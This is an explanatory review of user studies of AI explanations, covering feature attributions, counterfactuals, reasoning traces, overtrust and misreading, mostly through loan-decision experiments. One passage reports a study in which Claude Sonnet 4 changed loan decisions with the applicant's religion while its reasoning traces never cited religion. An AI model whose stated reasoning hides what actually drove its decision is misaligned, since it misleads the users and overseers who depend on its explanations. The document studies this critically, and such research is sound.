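# Recurring pitfalls in user studies of AI explanations: misreading, overtrust and confusion

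## What explanations are and how user studies test them

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. An explanation is information shown with an output and meant to tell the user why the system produced it. For example, a bank's software may show which entries on a rejected loan application counted against the applicant, and a chatbot may show its working before its answer. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2026) that MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a component that explained its advice. The need for explanations has grown since, because a modern system can contain hundreds of decision trees or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell by inspecting them why the system produced a particular output.

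Designers hope that an explanation will help people understand an AI system and decide when to follow its advice. Whether it does depends on the reader as well as the explanation, so researchers run user studies in which they show people explanations and record what happens. They often find that participants infer things the explanation does not contain, or accept a wrong answer because the explanation sounds right. Sometimes participants make worse decisions than they would have made without an explanation.

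### What a participant may see

Take an invented case. A woman asks a bank for £20,000. She earns £2,000 a month and has no credit history. The bank's AI system recommends rejection, and a loan officer has the final word. Next to the recommendation, the officer might see any of these:

- A feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its contribution: "No credit history: 45 towards rejection. Loan amount: 20 towards rejection. Income: 10 towards approval."
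- Similar examples: "Here are three earlier applicants with nearly the same details. The system rejected all three."
- A rule: "If there is no credit history and the loan exceeds £18,000, the system rejects in 95% of cases."
- A counterfactual, which describes a change that would have flipped the output: "For a loan of £14,000, with everything else the same, the system would have recommended approval."
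- A written justification: "This applicant has yet to show that she can repay a debt of this size."
- A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer: "Repayments would take £600 of her £2,000 a month. There is no credit history to offset that. Reject."

Most of these are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method, or a further request to the model, produces them after the output. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, which makes it tempting to read the trace as a record of what caused the answer. (It may not be, as will appear shortly.)

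Different kinds of explanation also answer different questions, even about the same decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) compares attributions with counterfactuals on real applications from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. The attributions came from SHAP, a popular method that borrows a formula from game theory for splitting a payout among players. SHAP estimates how much the output changes when a feature joins various combinations of the other features, and averages those changes. For four rejected loans, it ranked the loan amount as the most important feature every time. This ranking doesn't show that a smaller loan would have been approved, though an applicant might well conclude that it does. A counterfactual, by contrast, identifies a change that would have flipped the decision.

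### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the output. An explanation can have one and entirely lack the other.

Suppose the loan officer reads that the applicant lacks stable employment, but the system never received any data about employment. The explanation is unfaithful, even though it sounds like a good reason to refuse £20,000. Martens and colleagues use almost exactly this example in credit scoring. An officer who responds by checking the applicant's job record is checking something that played no part in the recommendation.

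Language models provide real examples. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of loan applications that differed in one attribute, then searched the reasoning traces for any use of that attribute as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Neither trace gave religion as a reason. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which was an insurmountable problem in one trace and outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Either trace would look sensible to a loan officer who saw only that one.

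A single flipped decision proves little, but across 2,500 applications the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of responses cited religion. The effect is small, and Arcuschin and colleagues warn that the altered sentences may have changed more than the intended attribute. Still, it seems unlikely that a reader could have detected the influence from the traces.

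A faithful explanation can also be unconvincing or too long to read. If a system relied on religion in a loan decision, a faithful trace would have to name religion as a reason, which most loan officers would rightly consider a terrible one. For a system made of a hundred decision trees, a printout of every tree would be as faithful as an explanation can be, but no officer would read it all.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps the user achieve a goal such as making a more accurate decision. Utility and faithfulness each need their own test. Participants generally cannot test faithfulness, because they see the explanation and the output but not the process that produced the output. When a study asks people how good an explanation is, their answers mostly concern plausibility.

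### Mental models, trust and reliance

A user's mental model is their set of beliefs about how a system works and when it fails. The loan officer may believe, for instance, that the system is strict about credit history and unreliable for the self-employed. A good explanation should correct such beliefs where they are wrong. Martens and colleagues point out that these beliefs can go wrong from the start if the user confuses why the system denied someone credit with why that person is not creditworthy. An explanation of the system's output covers only why the system denied the credit.

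Trust is an attitude towards the system, and reliance is what the user does with its advice. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues argue in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) for keeping the two separate. They build on the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. A questionnaire can measure trust, while reliance is visible in behaviour, such as whether the officer follows or overrides the recommendation.

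Researchers have not always observed the difference. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of two experiments from 2019 that both set out to measure trust. One counted how often participants went along with the machine's prediction and reported that explanations increased trust. The other used a survey scale and found no effect. The two results do not conflict, because the experiments measured different things. Neither measure is a good substitute for the other. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust, notes several in which questionnaire answers did not match behaviour.

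Overtrust is trust greater than the system's accuracy warrants. Overreliance is following the system's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting the advice when it is right. Lee and See called inappropriate reliance "misuse" and the rejection of a capable system "disuse". A user who overtrusts a system but never reads its recommendations does not overrely on it.

People can over-rely on AI recommendations even when they see no explanation. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a pilot study with loan decisions, participants followed 62.0% of the wrong recommendations when they saw no explanation, 62.5% when they saw feature-based explanations, and 70.9% when they saw predicted outcomes as the explanation. If the study had not included a group that saw no explanation, a reader might have blamed the explanations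 for all of the overreliance in the other two groups.

### A typical experiment

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, ran an experiment with most of the standard parts. They trained a model of 100 decision trees on a public dataset of 614 loan applications, holding some back for testing. The model was right about 83% of the time on those.

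They recruited 288 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each received £2.70 for a session that lasted 18 minutes on average, plus 12 pence for every correct decision in the main part. Five attention checks screened out people who were not reading. Each participant then joined one of six groups of about 48. One group saw only the application. A second also saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its 83% test accuracy. The other four saw all of this and an explanation:

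- the three most similar applications from the training data, with the AI's output for each;
- a bar chart of SHAP scores;
- a rule, with figures for how often it holds and how many cases it covers;
- three counterfactual versions of the application.

Participants practised on eight applications and learned the right answer after each. Then they decided eight more without feedback. A decision counted as correct if it matched the outcome on record. Cau and Spano chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on three of the eight, far more often than its stated accuracy implies, to see whether people would agree with it when it was wrong. They measured participants' accuracy, their agreement with the AI (the measure of reliance) and, on a seven-point scale, how difficult each decision felt. At the end, participants rated how easy the explanation was to understand.

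High AI confidence more than tripled the odds that participants agreed with the AI. The explanations had a much smaller effect. Cau and Spano had predicted that SHAP scores would produce the most accurate decisions, but the evidence for this did not meet their strict threshold, and neither did the evidence for counterfactuals. The abstract still credits counterfactuals with better accuracy, but that claim rests on exploratory analyses done after the planned tests, so it is best treated as a hypothesis to test in another experiment.

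Agreement is a rough measure of reliance, since a participant who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer alone. To account for this, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) had 306 participants judge each of ten loan applications unaided, then see the AI's advice and decide again. Participants were randomly assigned to interfaces so that the groups would differ systematically only in what was on the screen. Those who got advice with no explanation agreed with the AI in 74% of their final decisions, compared with 85% to 89% in the four groups that got explanations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so a finding that people used the advice more does not show that they decided better.

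In both experiments each participant saw only one kind of interface, which is called a between-subjects design. In a within-subjects design, everyone sees every version. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) used this second design to compare highlighted words with written explanations of why a product review might be fake, and all 166 participants judged both. A within-subjects design needs fewer people, but the version they see first can affect how they judge the next. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found a between-subjects design in about 55%, a within-subjects design in about 30% and a mixture in the rest.

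The two loan experiments are large for the field. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of 121 studies, found sample sizes from 3 to 680 people, with a mean of 95. Two-thirds of the studies had fewer than 100 participants.

### Three levels of evaluation

An experiment with paid volunteers on a website differs from real use in a setting such as a bank. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the classification that most of the field still uses to describe how closely a study resembles real use.

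In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task or part of it, such as loan officers deciding on loans or doctors making diagnoses. This type of evaluation gives the strongest evidence but is also the most expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones that people wrote for the same purpose.

Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the system's output from the input and the explanation, or name a change to the input that would flip the output. These proxy tasks are cheap and easy to control, but they must "maintain the essence of the target application", and it is often unclear whether they do.

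Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. The researcher computes a formal property of an explanation, such as how few features it contains, and uses it as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this appropriate mainly after studies with people have shown that the property matters. They also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

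Cau and Spano's experiment is human-grounded, although it looks realistic because it used real loan applications. The participants rated their own experience of loan approval at 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a mistake cost them 12 pence.

### How often anyone tests on people

Papers on explainable AI rarely test their explanations on people, though estimates of how rarely vary. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report the lowest figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 also contained a phrase suggesting tests with people. Three reviewers read each of these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation on humans.

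This is almost certainly an undercount. The search looked for words such as "human" or "user" directly before words such as "evaluation", "experiment" or "feedback". It left out "user study", the most common name for such research, and "participants", so a paper whose abstract announced a user study with 200 participants could have been counted among the 99%. Rong and colleagues found 97 papers that had tested people in five years of just nine conferences, so it is hard to believe that all of Scopus held only 128 over a decade. Their count can't be used to estimate the rate, because they selected only papers that had tested people. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%.

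Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a better estimate for machine learning research. They took 617 explainability papers from the three main machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and had a language model answer fixed questions about each. According to the model's answers, 11% of the papers included a user study, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 77% proposed a new method. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate. Rong and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 20% for evaluations of explanations generally. Conferences on human-computer interaction, which Moshkovitz and colleagues left out, publish more user studies. Between one in ten and one in five papers from the people who invent explanation methods probably include a test on people.

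Some of those tests are weak. Of the 128 papers that passed Suh and colleagues' check, 13 did not report how many people took part. In many others, participants only answered yes or no to whether they found the output explainable, or said whether they preferred the new method or an obviously worse alternative.

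## How users misread explanations

An accurate explanation can still leave its reader with a false belief about the system. Suppose the loan officer sees a score of 45 towards rejection next to "No credit history". He might draw several conclusions that the score doesn't support. He might conclude that the system always counts a missing credit history this heavily, which turns a score for one applicant into a general rule. He might think the applicant would get the loan if she had a credit history, which treats a contribution as a cause. Or he might make up a reason for the score, perhaps that people without a credit history are bad with money.

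In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people notice the limits of what an explanation tells them. They showed 200 people in the UK four explanations of a model that predicts the risk of a chronic disease: a bar chart of each feature's importance to the model, a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary, a counterfactual, and the model itself, written out as an equation or a decision tree. The models were simple enough for the explanations to be exactly right, so a faulty explanation could not cause a misreading.

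For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. With the bar chart, for instance, participants couldn't infer whether raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars show how much each feature matters to the model but not whether it raises or lowers the prediction.

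Participants did best with the bar chart or the map when a statement could be judged true or false. They were also most likely with these two explanations to answer "true" or "false" when the right answer was "impossible to infer". Those who made this mistake were more confident than those who avoided it. The quiz format may account for some of the effect, since people tend to assume that a question has an answer. Each explanation also had its own statements, some of which may have been more tempting than others. Still, the result is a reason for caution when choosing the explanation that users find easiest.

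### One set of scores, three different models

Reading a contribution as an effect is risky, as a small example shows. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (approve) if an applicant has both a job and a credit history, and 0 otherwise. One applicant has both, so her output is 1. She is compared with a baseline applicant who has neither, whose output is 0. A feature attribution has to split this difference of 1 between the two features.

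The Shapley formula behind SHAP averages what each feature adds over every possible order of adding them. Here there are two orders:

- Job, then credit history: the job alone changes nothing, so it adds 0. The credit history then takes the output from 0 to 1, so it adds 1.
- Credit history, then job: the credit history adds 0 and the job adds 1.

Each feature therefore scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1, as they should.

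A reader who sees a score of 0.5 next to "job" will naturally expect the output to fall to 0.5 if the applicant loses her job, but it falls to 0. The scores are correct, but they are averages. Half of the job's average comes from a case in which the applicant has no credit history and a job makes no difference. The reader is asking about an applicant who has a credit history.

Other models would give her exactly the same scores:

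| Rule the model follows | Score for job | Score for credit history | Output with both | Output without the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only with both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Add half a point for each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Approve with either | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Readers cannot tell from the scores alone which of these models produced them. Most people seem to assume the model in the middle row, where each feature has a fixed effect. In the other two rows the features interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the other. Models made of many decision trees contain many interactions.

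The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is someone who has a job but no credit history, the same applicant's credit history scores 1 and their job scores 0. SHAP usually uses the average output over a dataset as its baseline, so a score measures a departure from that average, which is rarely what a loan officer or an applicant wants to know.

Even a reader who interprets an explanation correctly learns only about the model. A high score for marriage in a model that predicts income doesn't mean that getting married would raise anyone's salary.

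### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested in three stages whether people who build models for a living read such charts correctly. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about the problems they met in their daily work, and identified six common ones.

Next they built these problems into an exercise and watched 11 data scientists work through it. The exercise used 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each participant had a printed tutorial. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. Users can look at these curves directly, so they need no post-hoc explanation.

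| Problem | What participants faced | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age changed to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employment listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education included twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Working hours grouped into wide bands | 3 of 11 |
| Changes over time | A question about whether a model from 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
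| Too few cases to learn from | A request to improve the model on the basis of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

The average participant noticed about two and a half of the six problems, but this overstates how well participants understood the charts. A data scientist can see that 1994 data is out of date, or that 20 errors are too few to learn from, without understanding the charts. The other four problems were faults in the data that the charts could have helped to expose, and participants noticed them in 11 of 44 possible cases. The scoring was also lenient, since any sign of confusion, any suspicion or any wish for more tests counted as noticing. Participants still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

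Some participants saw the fault in the age data and explained it away. Changing many high earners' ages to 38 had made the model's predictions spike at that age. One participant remarked on the spike, admitted to not knowing the reason for it, and decided it made sense because the explanation clearly showed it. Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. The test and SHAP agreed because both used the same altered data.

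Kaur and colleagues had no group that worked without a tool, so we can't tell from their exercise whether the charts helped a little, did nothing or made people less watchful.

The last stage was a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. For 97 of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the charts so that the least influential features appeared to be the most influential.

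Participants had to describe what the score on one axis of each chart represented. For charts that explained a single prediction, 5.6% of the descriptions were accurate, 16.4% were partly accurate, 23.4% only repeated the axis title, and 54.6% showed no understanding. For charts of the model as a whole, only 1.9% were accurate. Many participants mistook the score for the model's prediction or for the true answer for the person in question.

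Mistaking a SHAP score for the model's prediction, when it is one feature's contribution to that prediction, is a more serious error than being unable to define the score. Asking users for a definition is a demanding test, since many people use a thermometer without being able to define a degree.

The manipulated charts should have made participants suspicious, and those who saw them were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they rated the explanations no less reasonable, and the model no less ready for use, than the other participants did. Few people in either group voiced suspicion. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated the model's readiness above the midpoint of the scale.

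Many participants filled gaps in the explanations with their own stories. One approved of the model's higher estimates for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit, although the charts contained nothing about inheritance. Another, looking at manipulated charts, plausibly described an educated, married, full-time worker and decided that the high predicted income made sense. Most people could invent a story like this for almost any list of features, so a plausible story is poor evidence that the list is right.

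Experience helped, though less than the paper suggests. Participants who had used machine learning for longer had less confidence in the explanations and the models, and were slower to recommend the model for use. Kaur and colleagues call these links strong, but the correlations between experience and confidence are only −0.17 and −0.27, and the analyses were not planned. Participants with a GAM also read the charts more accurately and with less effort than those with SHAP.

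### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate their understanding of things other than AI. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people rate their understanding of something lower after they have to explain how it works. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and researchers have since found it for things as familiar as bicycles. One proposed reason is that people who can name the parts of a system mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. A list of feature scores is similar to a list of parts, so it may lead users to make the same mistake.

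*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same illusion in people who read Shapley scores. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website, where a model of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default. A table showed 16 loan requests at a time. Red cells marked scores that raised the predicted risk from a baseline of 32%, blue cells marked scores that lowered it, and stronger colours marked larger scores. Participants could load another 16 requests, or invent a borrower and see the prediction.

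Forty people, recruited through a university, took part over video with a moderator. Another 107 did the study alone through Prolific. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 1 meant being able to name the features the model used, 4 meant knowing their relative importance, and 7 meant also knowing how individual values count and interact. These were the average ratings:

| Stage just completed | With a moderator | Alone |
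|---|---|---|
| Looking at predictions without explanations | not included | 4.33 |
| Exploring the Shapley scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's answers in eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The ratings held steady or rose slightly while people answered the test questions, then fell once people saw how badly they had done. Out of eight questions, the moderated group got 2.85 right on average and the others 2.66, compared with 1.86 for someone guessing.

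In the moderated group, ratings had already fallen when participants tried to write down how the model worked. They had spent nearly ten minutes exploring the scores, compared with less than four for people working alone, and they also spent longer writing. It seems people can discover gaps in their own understanding, but only if they make a real effort to explain what they know.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments show how people turn a local score into a general rule. One soon decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of everything else, and only later found a case that contradicted this. Others remembered part of a pattern, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also affected the prediction. Some assumed that having more dependents would always push the prediction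 in the same direction, and called the AI illogical when it didn't.

The explanations may have contributed little to this illusion. People working alone rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanation, and the Shapley scores added only 0.42. Anyone who learns that they got three of eight questions right will probably rate their understanding lower, whatever they saw beforehand. To separate these effects, Chromik and colleagues would have needed a group that took the test after seeing only the predictions. Their result is better evidence that Shapley scores did not correct overconfidence than that they caused it.

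### Faith in numbers

Training in AI might help people who overrate their understanding of scores. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The two groups were similar in age and education.

All of them watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots ran on the same algorithm and made exactly the same moves. They differed only in the messages on the screen:

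- One robot's messages gave a reason for each move in ordinary English.
- Another's only announced the move, as in "I will move right".
- The third's consisted of a row of numbers without labels.

The numbers were Q-values, the algorithm's learned estimates of how much future reward each available action will lead to. The robot takes the action with the highest value. Q-values don't contain any reason why one action is better than another. Participants did not know what the numbers were or which action each belonged to.

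Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how understandable they were, and explained their rankings in writing. The robot that gave reasons ranked highest overall. The AI students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. The online workers preferred the announcing robot to the one with the numbers on four of the five qualities and had no clear preference on intelligence.

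The two groups gave different reasons for trusting the numbers. The students associated numbers with logic and algorithms, and many believed they could use the numbers to find and fix faults, even if they couldn't make sense of them yet. Some of the online workers took their confusion as a sign of the robot's intelligence. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

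The students' result deserves more weight because it appears in their rankings as well as their comments, while the evidence for the online workers is the lack of a preference and some remarks. The students' faith in the numbers was also partly justified. A few of them worked out that the highest number marked the next move, though that wouldn't help anyone find out why the robot had learned to prefer it.

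Ehsan and colleagues had included the numbers as a point of comparison. They did not expect the numbers to explain much, and they had not meant to deceive the participants. Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, had already used an early account of this experiment to introduce the term "explainability pitfall". It refers to a harmful effect of an explanation, such as misplaced trust, that arises without any intention to manipulate the user. They contrast it with a dark pattern, which is a design that tricks people on purpose. A pitfall could become a dark pattern if a company learned how much numbers impress people and added some for that reason alone.

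Pitfalls and deceptive design need different remedies. A ban on deceptive design wouldn't prevent pitfalls, and designers have to watch how people respond to find them, because examining their own motives won't reveal them. Ehsan and Riedl recommend studies with more varied users, training for designers and users, and explanations that prompt people to reflect, for example by asking what would happen if the situation were different. These suggestions are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them. The robot experiment recorded opinions, not decisions, so it shows misplaced faith but not that anyone was harmed.

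### Reading a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is written in ordinary sentences, and users read it as they would human writing. If one sentence states a fact and a later one uses it, they assume that the model got the fact from the earlier sentence.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this assumption by deleting sentences. They took traces that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written while solving 15 school maths problems. The test worked like this:

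1. Choose a target sentence in the trace.
2. Delete one earlier sentence and leave everything else before the target in place.
3. Have the model write the next sentence again from that point, with its random element switched off so that only the deletion can make a difference.
4. Have another AI model judge whether the new sentence means the same as the original target. If it doesn't, the deleted sentence influenced the target.

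Participants saw the problem, the trace up to the target, and four earlier sentences, and had to pick the only one of the four that had this influence. As a hint, they also saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote after the deletion.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions and got 29% right overall, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Scientific background, familiarity with reasoning traces and time spent on a question made no detectable difference to accuracy.

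Accuracy differed widely between the models. Participants were right 37.8% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's traces, well above chance, but only 20.9% of the time on Qwen3-32B's, which is below chance and suggests that something in those traces drew people towards the wrong sentences. But with only about 25 questions per model, the gap may be due as much to the particular questions as to the models.

The answers participants agreed on were often wrong too. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer. Levy and colleagues report that these shared answers were 42% accurate in their abstract and 40% everywhere else. The correct figure must be 40%, or ten questions, because 42% of 25 is ten and a half. Guessing would get about six right, so the shared answers may be a little better than chance, but 25 questions are too few to be sure.

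### Is deletion a fair test?

The test is reasonable because anyone who uses a trace to explain an answer has to know which steps depended on which others. The instructions also told participants exactly what to look for, so they were not answering a different question by mistake.

In one of the questions, James runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week, and the task is to find his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", but a sensible reader might well pick the option that restates the problem, since it includes the 60 metres.

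Deleting the restatement changes nothing because the model can still get the 60 metres from the problem itself. As with the earlier "approve with either" model, removing one of two sources that supply the same fact has no effect, even if the model uses both. A test that deletes one sentence at a time will therefore miss every influence that another source duplicates. Deleting the remark about going step by step does change how the model begins its next sentence, but the model might still have stated the length of the sprint one sentence later.

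In another question, the target is "Wait, is that right?", near the end of a long calculation about the price of glasses, and the correct answer is the first sentence of the trace, "Okay, let's see." It is hard to see how anyone could have worked that out. With random sampling turned off, the model always writes whatever is most likely to come next, so if two continuations were almost equally likely, deleting a trivial sentence could change which one it writes. The test counts this the same way as the loss of a vital fact.

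The test fairly measures whether people can predict a model's next sentence. But it is too narrow to show whether they understand how the model reached its answer, because Levy and colleagues did not measure whether the deletions changed any answers.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measure how much a given sentence in a reasoning trace affects the model's answer. They cut off the trace just before the sentence, have the model finish it 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. Then they do the same from just after the sentence. The sentence's importance is the difference between the two proportions. In one geometry problem, a sentence that questioned the position of a point raised the proportion from about 52% to 94%, because it led the model to a sign error. A similar-looking sentence, which proposed checking the setup of the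 problem, made no difference.

Du and colleagues then asked AI models to pick out the important sentences from the text alone. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. Special training helped a good deal with traces that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with those that ended in a right one. Because the judges were models, the result is only indirect evidence about people. Still, it suggests that the difficulty isn't just a product of the deletion test, and that the text lacks much of the information a reader would need.

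They also found that traces for easy problems contained important sentences less often. One of their easy sets was GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems that Levy and colleagues also used. On such problems a model may be almost certain to reach its answer whatever any one sentence contains, so a reader has little to detect. Harder problems would test human readers better.

*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning trace can play an important part in producing an answer, and can sometimes read as a logical series of steps, without faithfully explaining the computation. Readers go wrong when they treat the trace's usefulness to the model and its logical appearance as evidence of faithfulness.

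People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found reasoning traces long and repetitive when checking them for errors. They struggled to connect premises with conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Some examined the opening plan, while others went straight to the key results or to passages where the model repeated itself.

A tidier layout may not stop users from misreading explanations. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or broke the problem into parts, but simpler step-by-step traces helped them more in checking the answer. With their preferred formats, they reported more errors in reasoning that was correct, and they expressed high trust while being less willing to check.

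## Why plausible explanations raise trust in wrong answers

Suppose the loan officer's system wrongly recommends rejecting a good applicant and explains that she has not yet shown she can repay a debt this large. The explanation may well persuade him. It is true of her, but it is also true of many people who go on to repay.

Researchers have proposed several causes of this kind of mistake, most of which Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, bring together:

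- People take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.
- Fluent, long or confident text makes an answer seem more likely to be right.
- Checking an explanation takes effort, which people prefer to save.
- People lack the knowledge or information they would need to check it.

These causes can work together, and few experiments separate them, though they should lead to different results. For instance, if having any explanation is enough to raise trust, a bad explanation should persuade people about as well as a good one.

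### Beer, books and logic puzzles

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the best-known experiments on this problem, with more than 1,500 online workers. Each participant classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so people and the AI had a fair chance to correct each other's mistakes. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

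Participants who judged reviews earned five cents for each correct answer, plus a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which nobody could do by copying the AI. They also found out after each item whether they had been right. About 100 people worked in each group, and the groups saw different things:

- no AI help;
- the AI's recommendation and its confidence;
- the same, with an explanation of the recommended answer;
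- the same, with explanations of the AI's top two answers;
- an "adaptive" version, which explained the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

For the reviews, some participants saw highlighted words that had influenced the AI, while others saw phrases that a researcher had picked out. For the LSAT, a researcher condensed a study guide's explanations of the right answers, then wrote an equally polished argument for each wrong answer. Participants therefore read a carefully written argument for the AI's answer even when it was wrong.

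On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right. With the AI's recommendation and confidence they got 89%, which was also better than the AI alone. When highlighted words were added as an explanation they got 88%, and the difference from 89% could easily be chance. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

The averages hide what happened when the AI was wrong. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If the AI is right 84% of the time, it gives about five times as many right answers as wrong ones, so a gain of one percentage point in people's accuracy when it is right cancels a loss of five points when it is wrong.

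Bansal and colleagues conclude in their abstract that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of its correctness". This is too general, because on the book reviews people who saw explanations did 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's errors there were easy to spot, so participants learned to ignore it. But they also write that the AI's errors resembled human errors more on book reviews than on the other tasks, which is hard to reconcile with their suggestion. Chance may have affected the results, because the AI was wrong on only eight reviews in each set and seven LSAT questions, and everyone saw the same ones.

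The adaptive explanations made people agree less with the AI when it was unsure, but didn't make them more accurate. Someone who rightly doubts the AI's answer to an LSAT question still has to find the right one among the other three.

### The presence of an explanation

Some evidence suggests that people trust a system just because it offers an explanation. The AI students in Ehsan and colleagues' robot experiment ranked a robot as more intelligent when it displayed numbers they couldn't interpret. Other researchers have found that placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but add no relevant information, can also raise trust.

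Kim and colleagues tested the effect of an explanation's presence more directly. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. The participants took contradictions in its explanations as a warning and looked for sources to check its claims.

In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model whose responses the researchers had prepared using real chatbots. Theta's answers were either right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations. The explanations gave reasons to believe the answer but did not describe how the model had reached it.

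Explanations made people more likely to follow an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people less likely to follow wrong answers and more likely to follow right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. Both made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed a mistake.

People followed a wrong answer less often when its explanation contradicted itself than when it had no explanation. So people seem to pay some attention to what an explanation contains, and not just to whether there is one. But the contradictions occurred naturally, in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so those three questions may have differed in other ways.

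### Length and tone

A language model can write a long, confident explanation for an answer it has little basis for. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this misleads people, using GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

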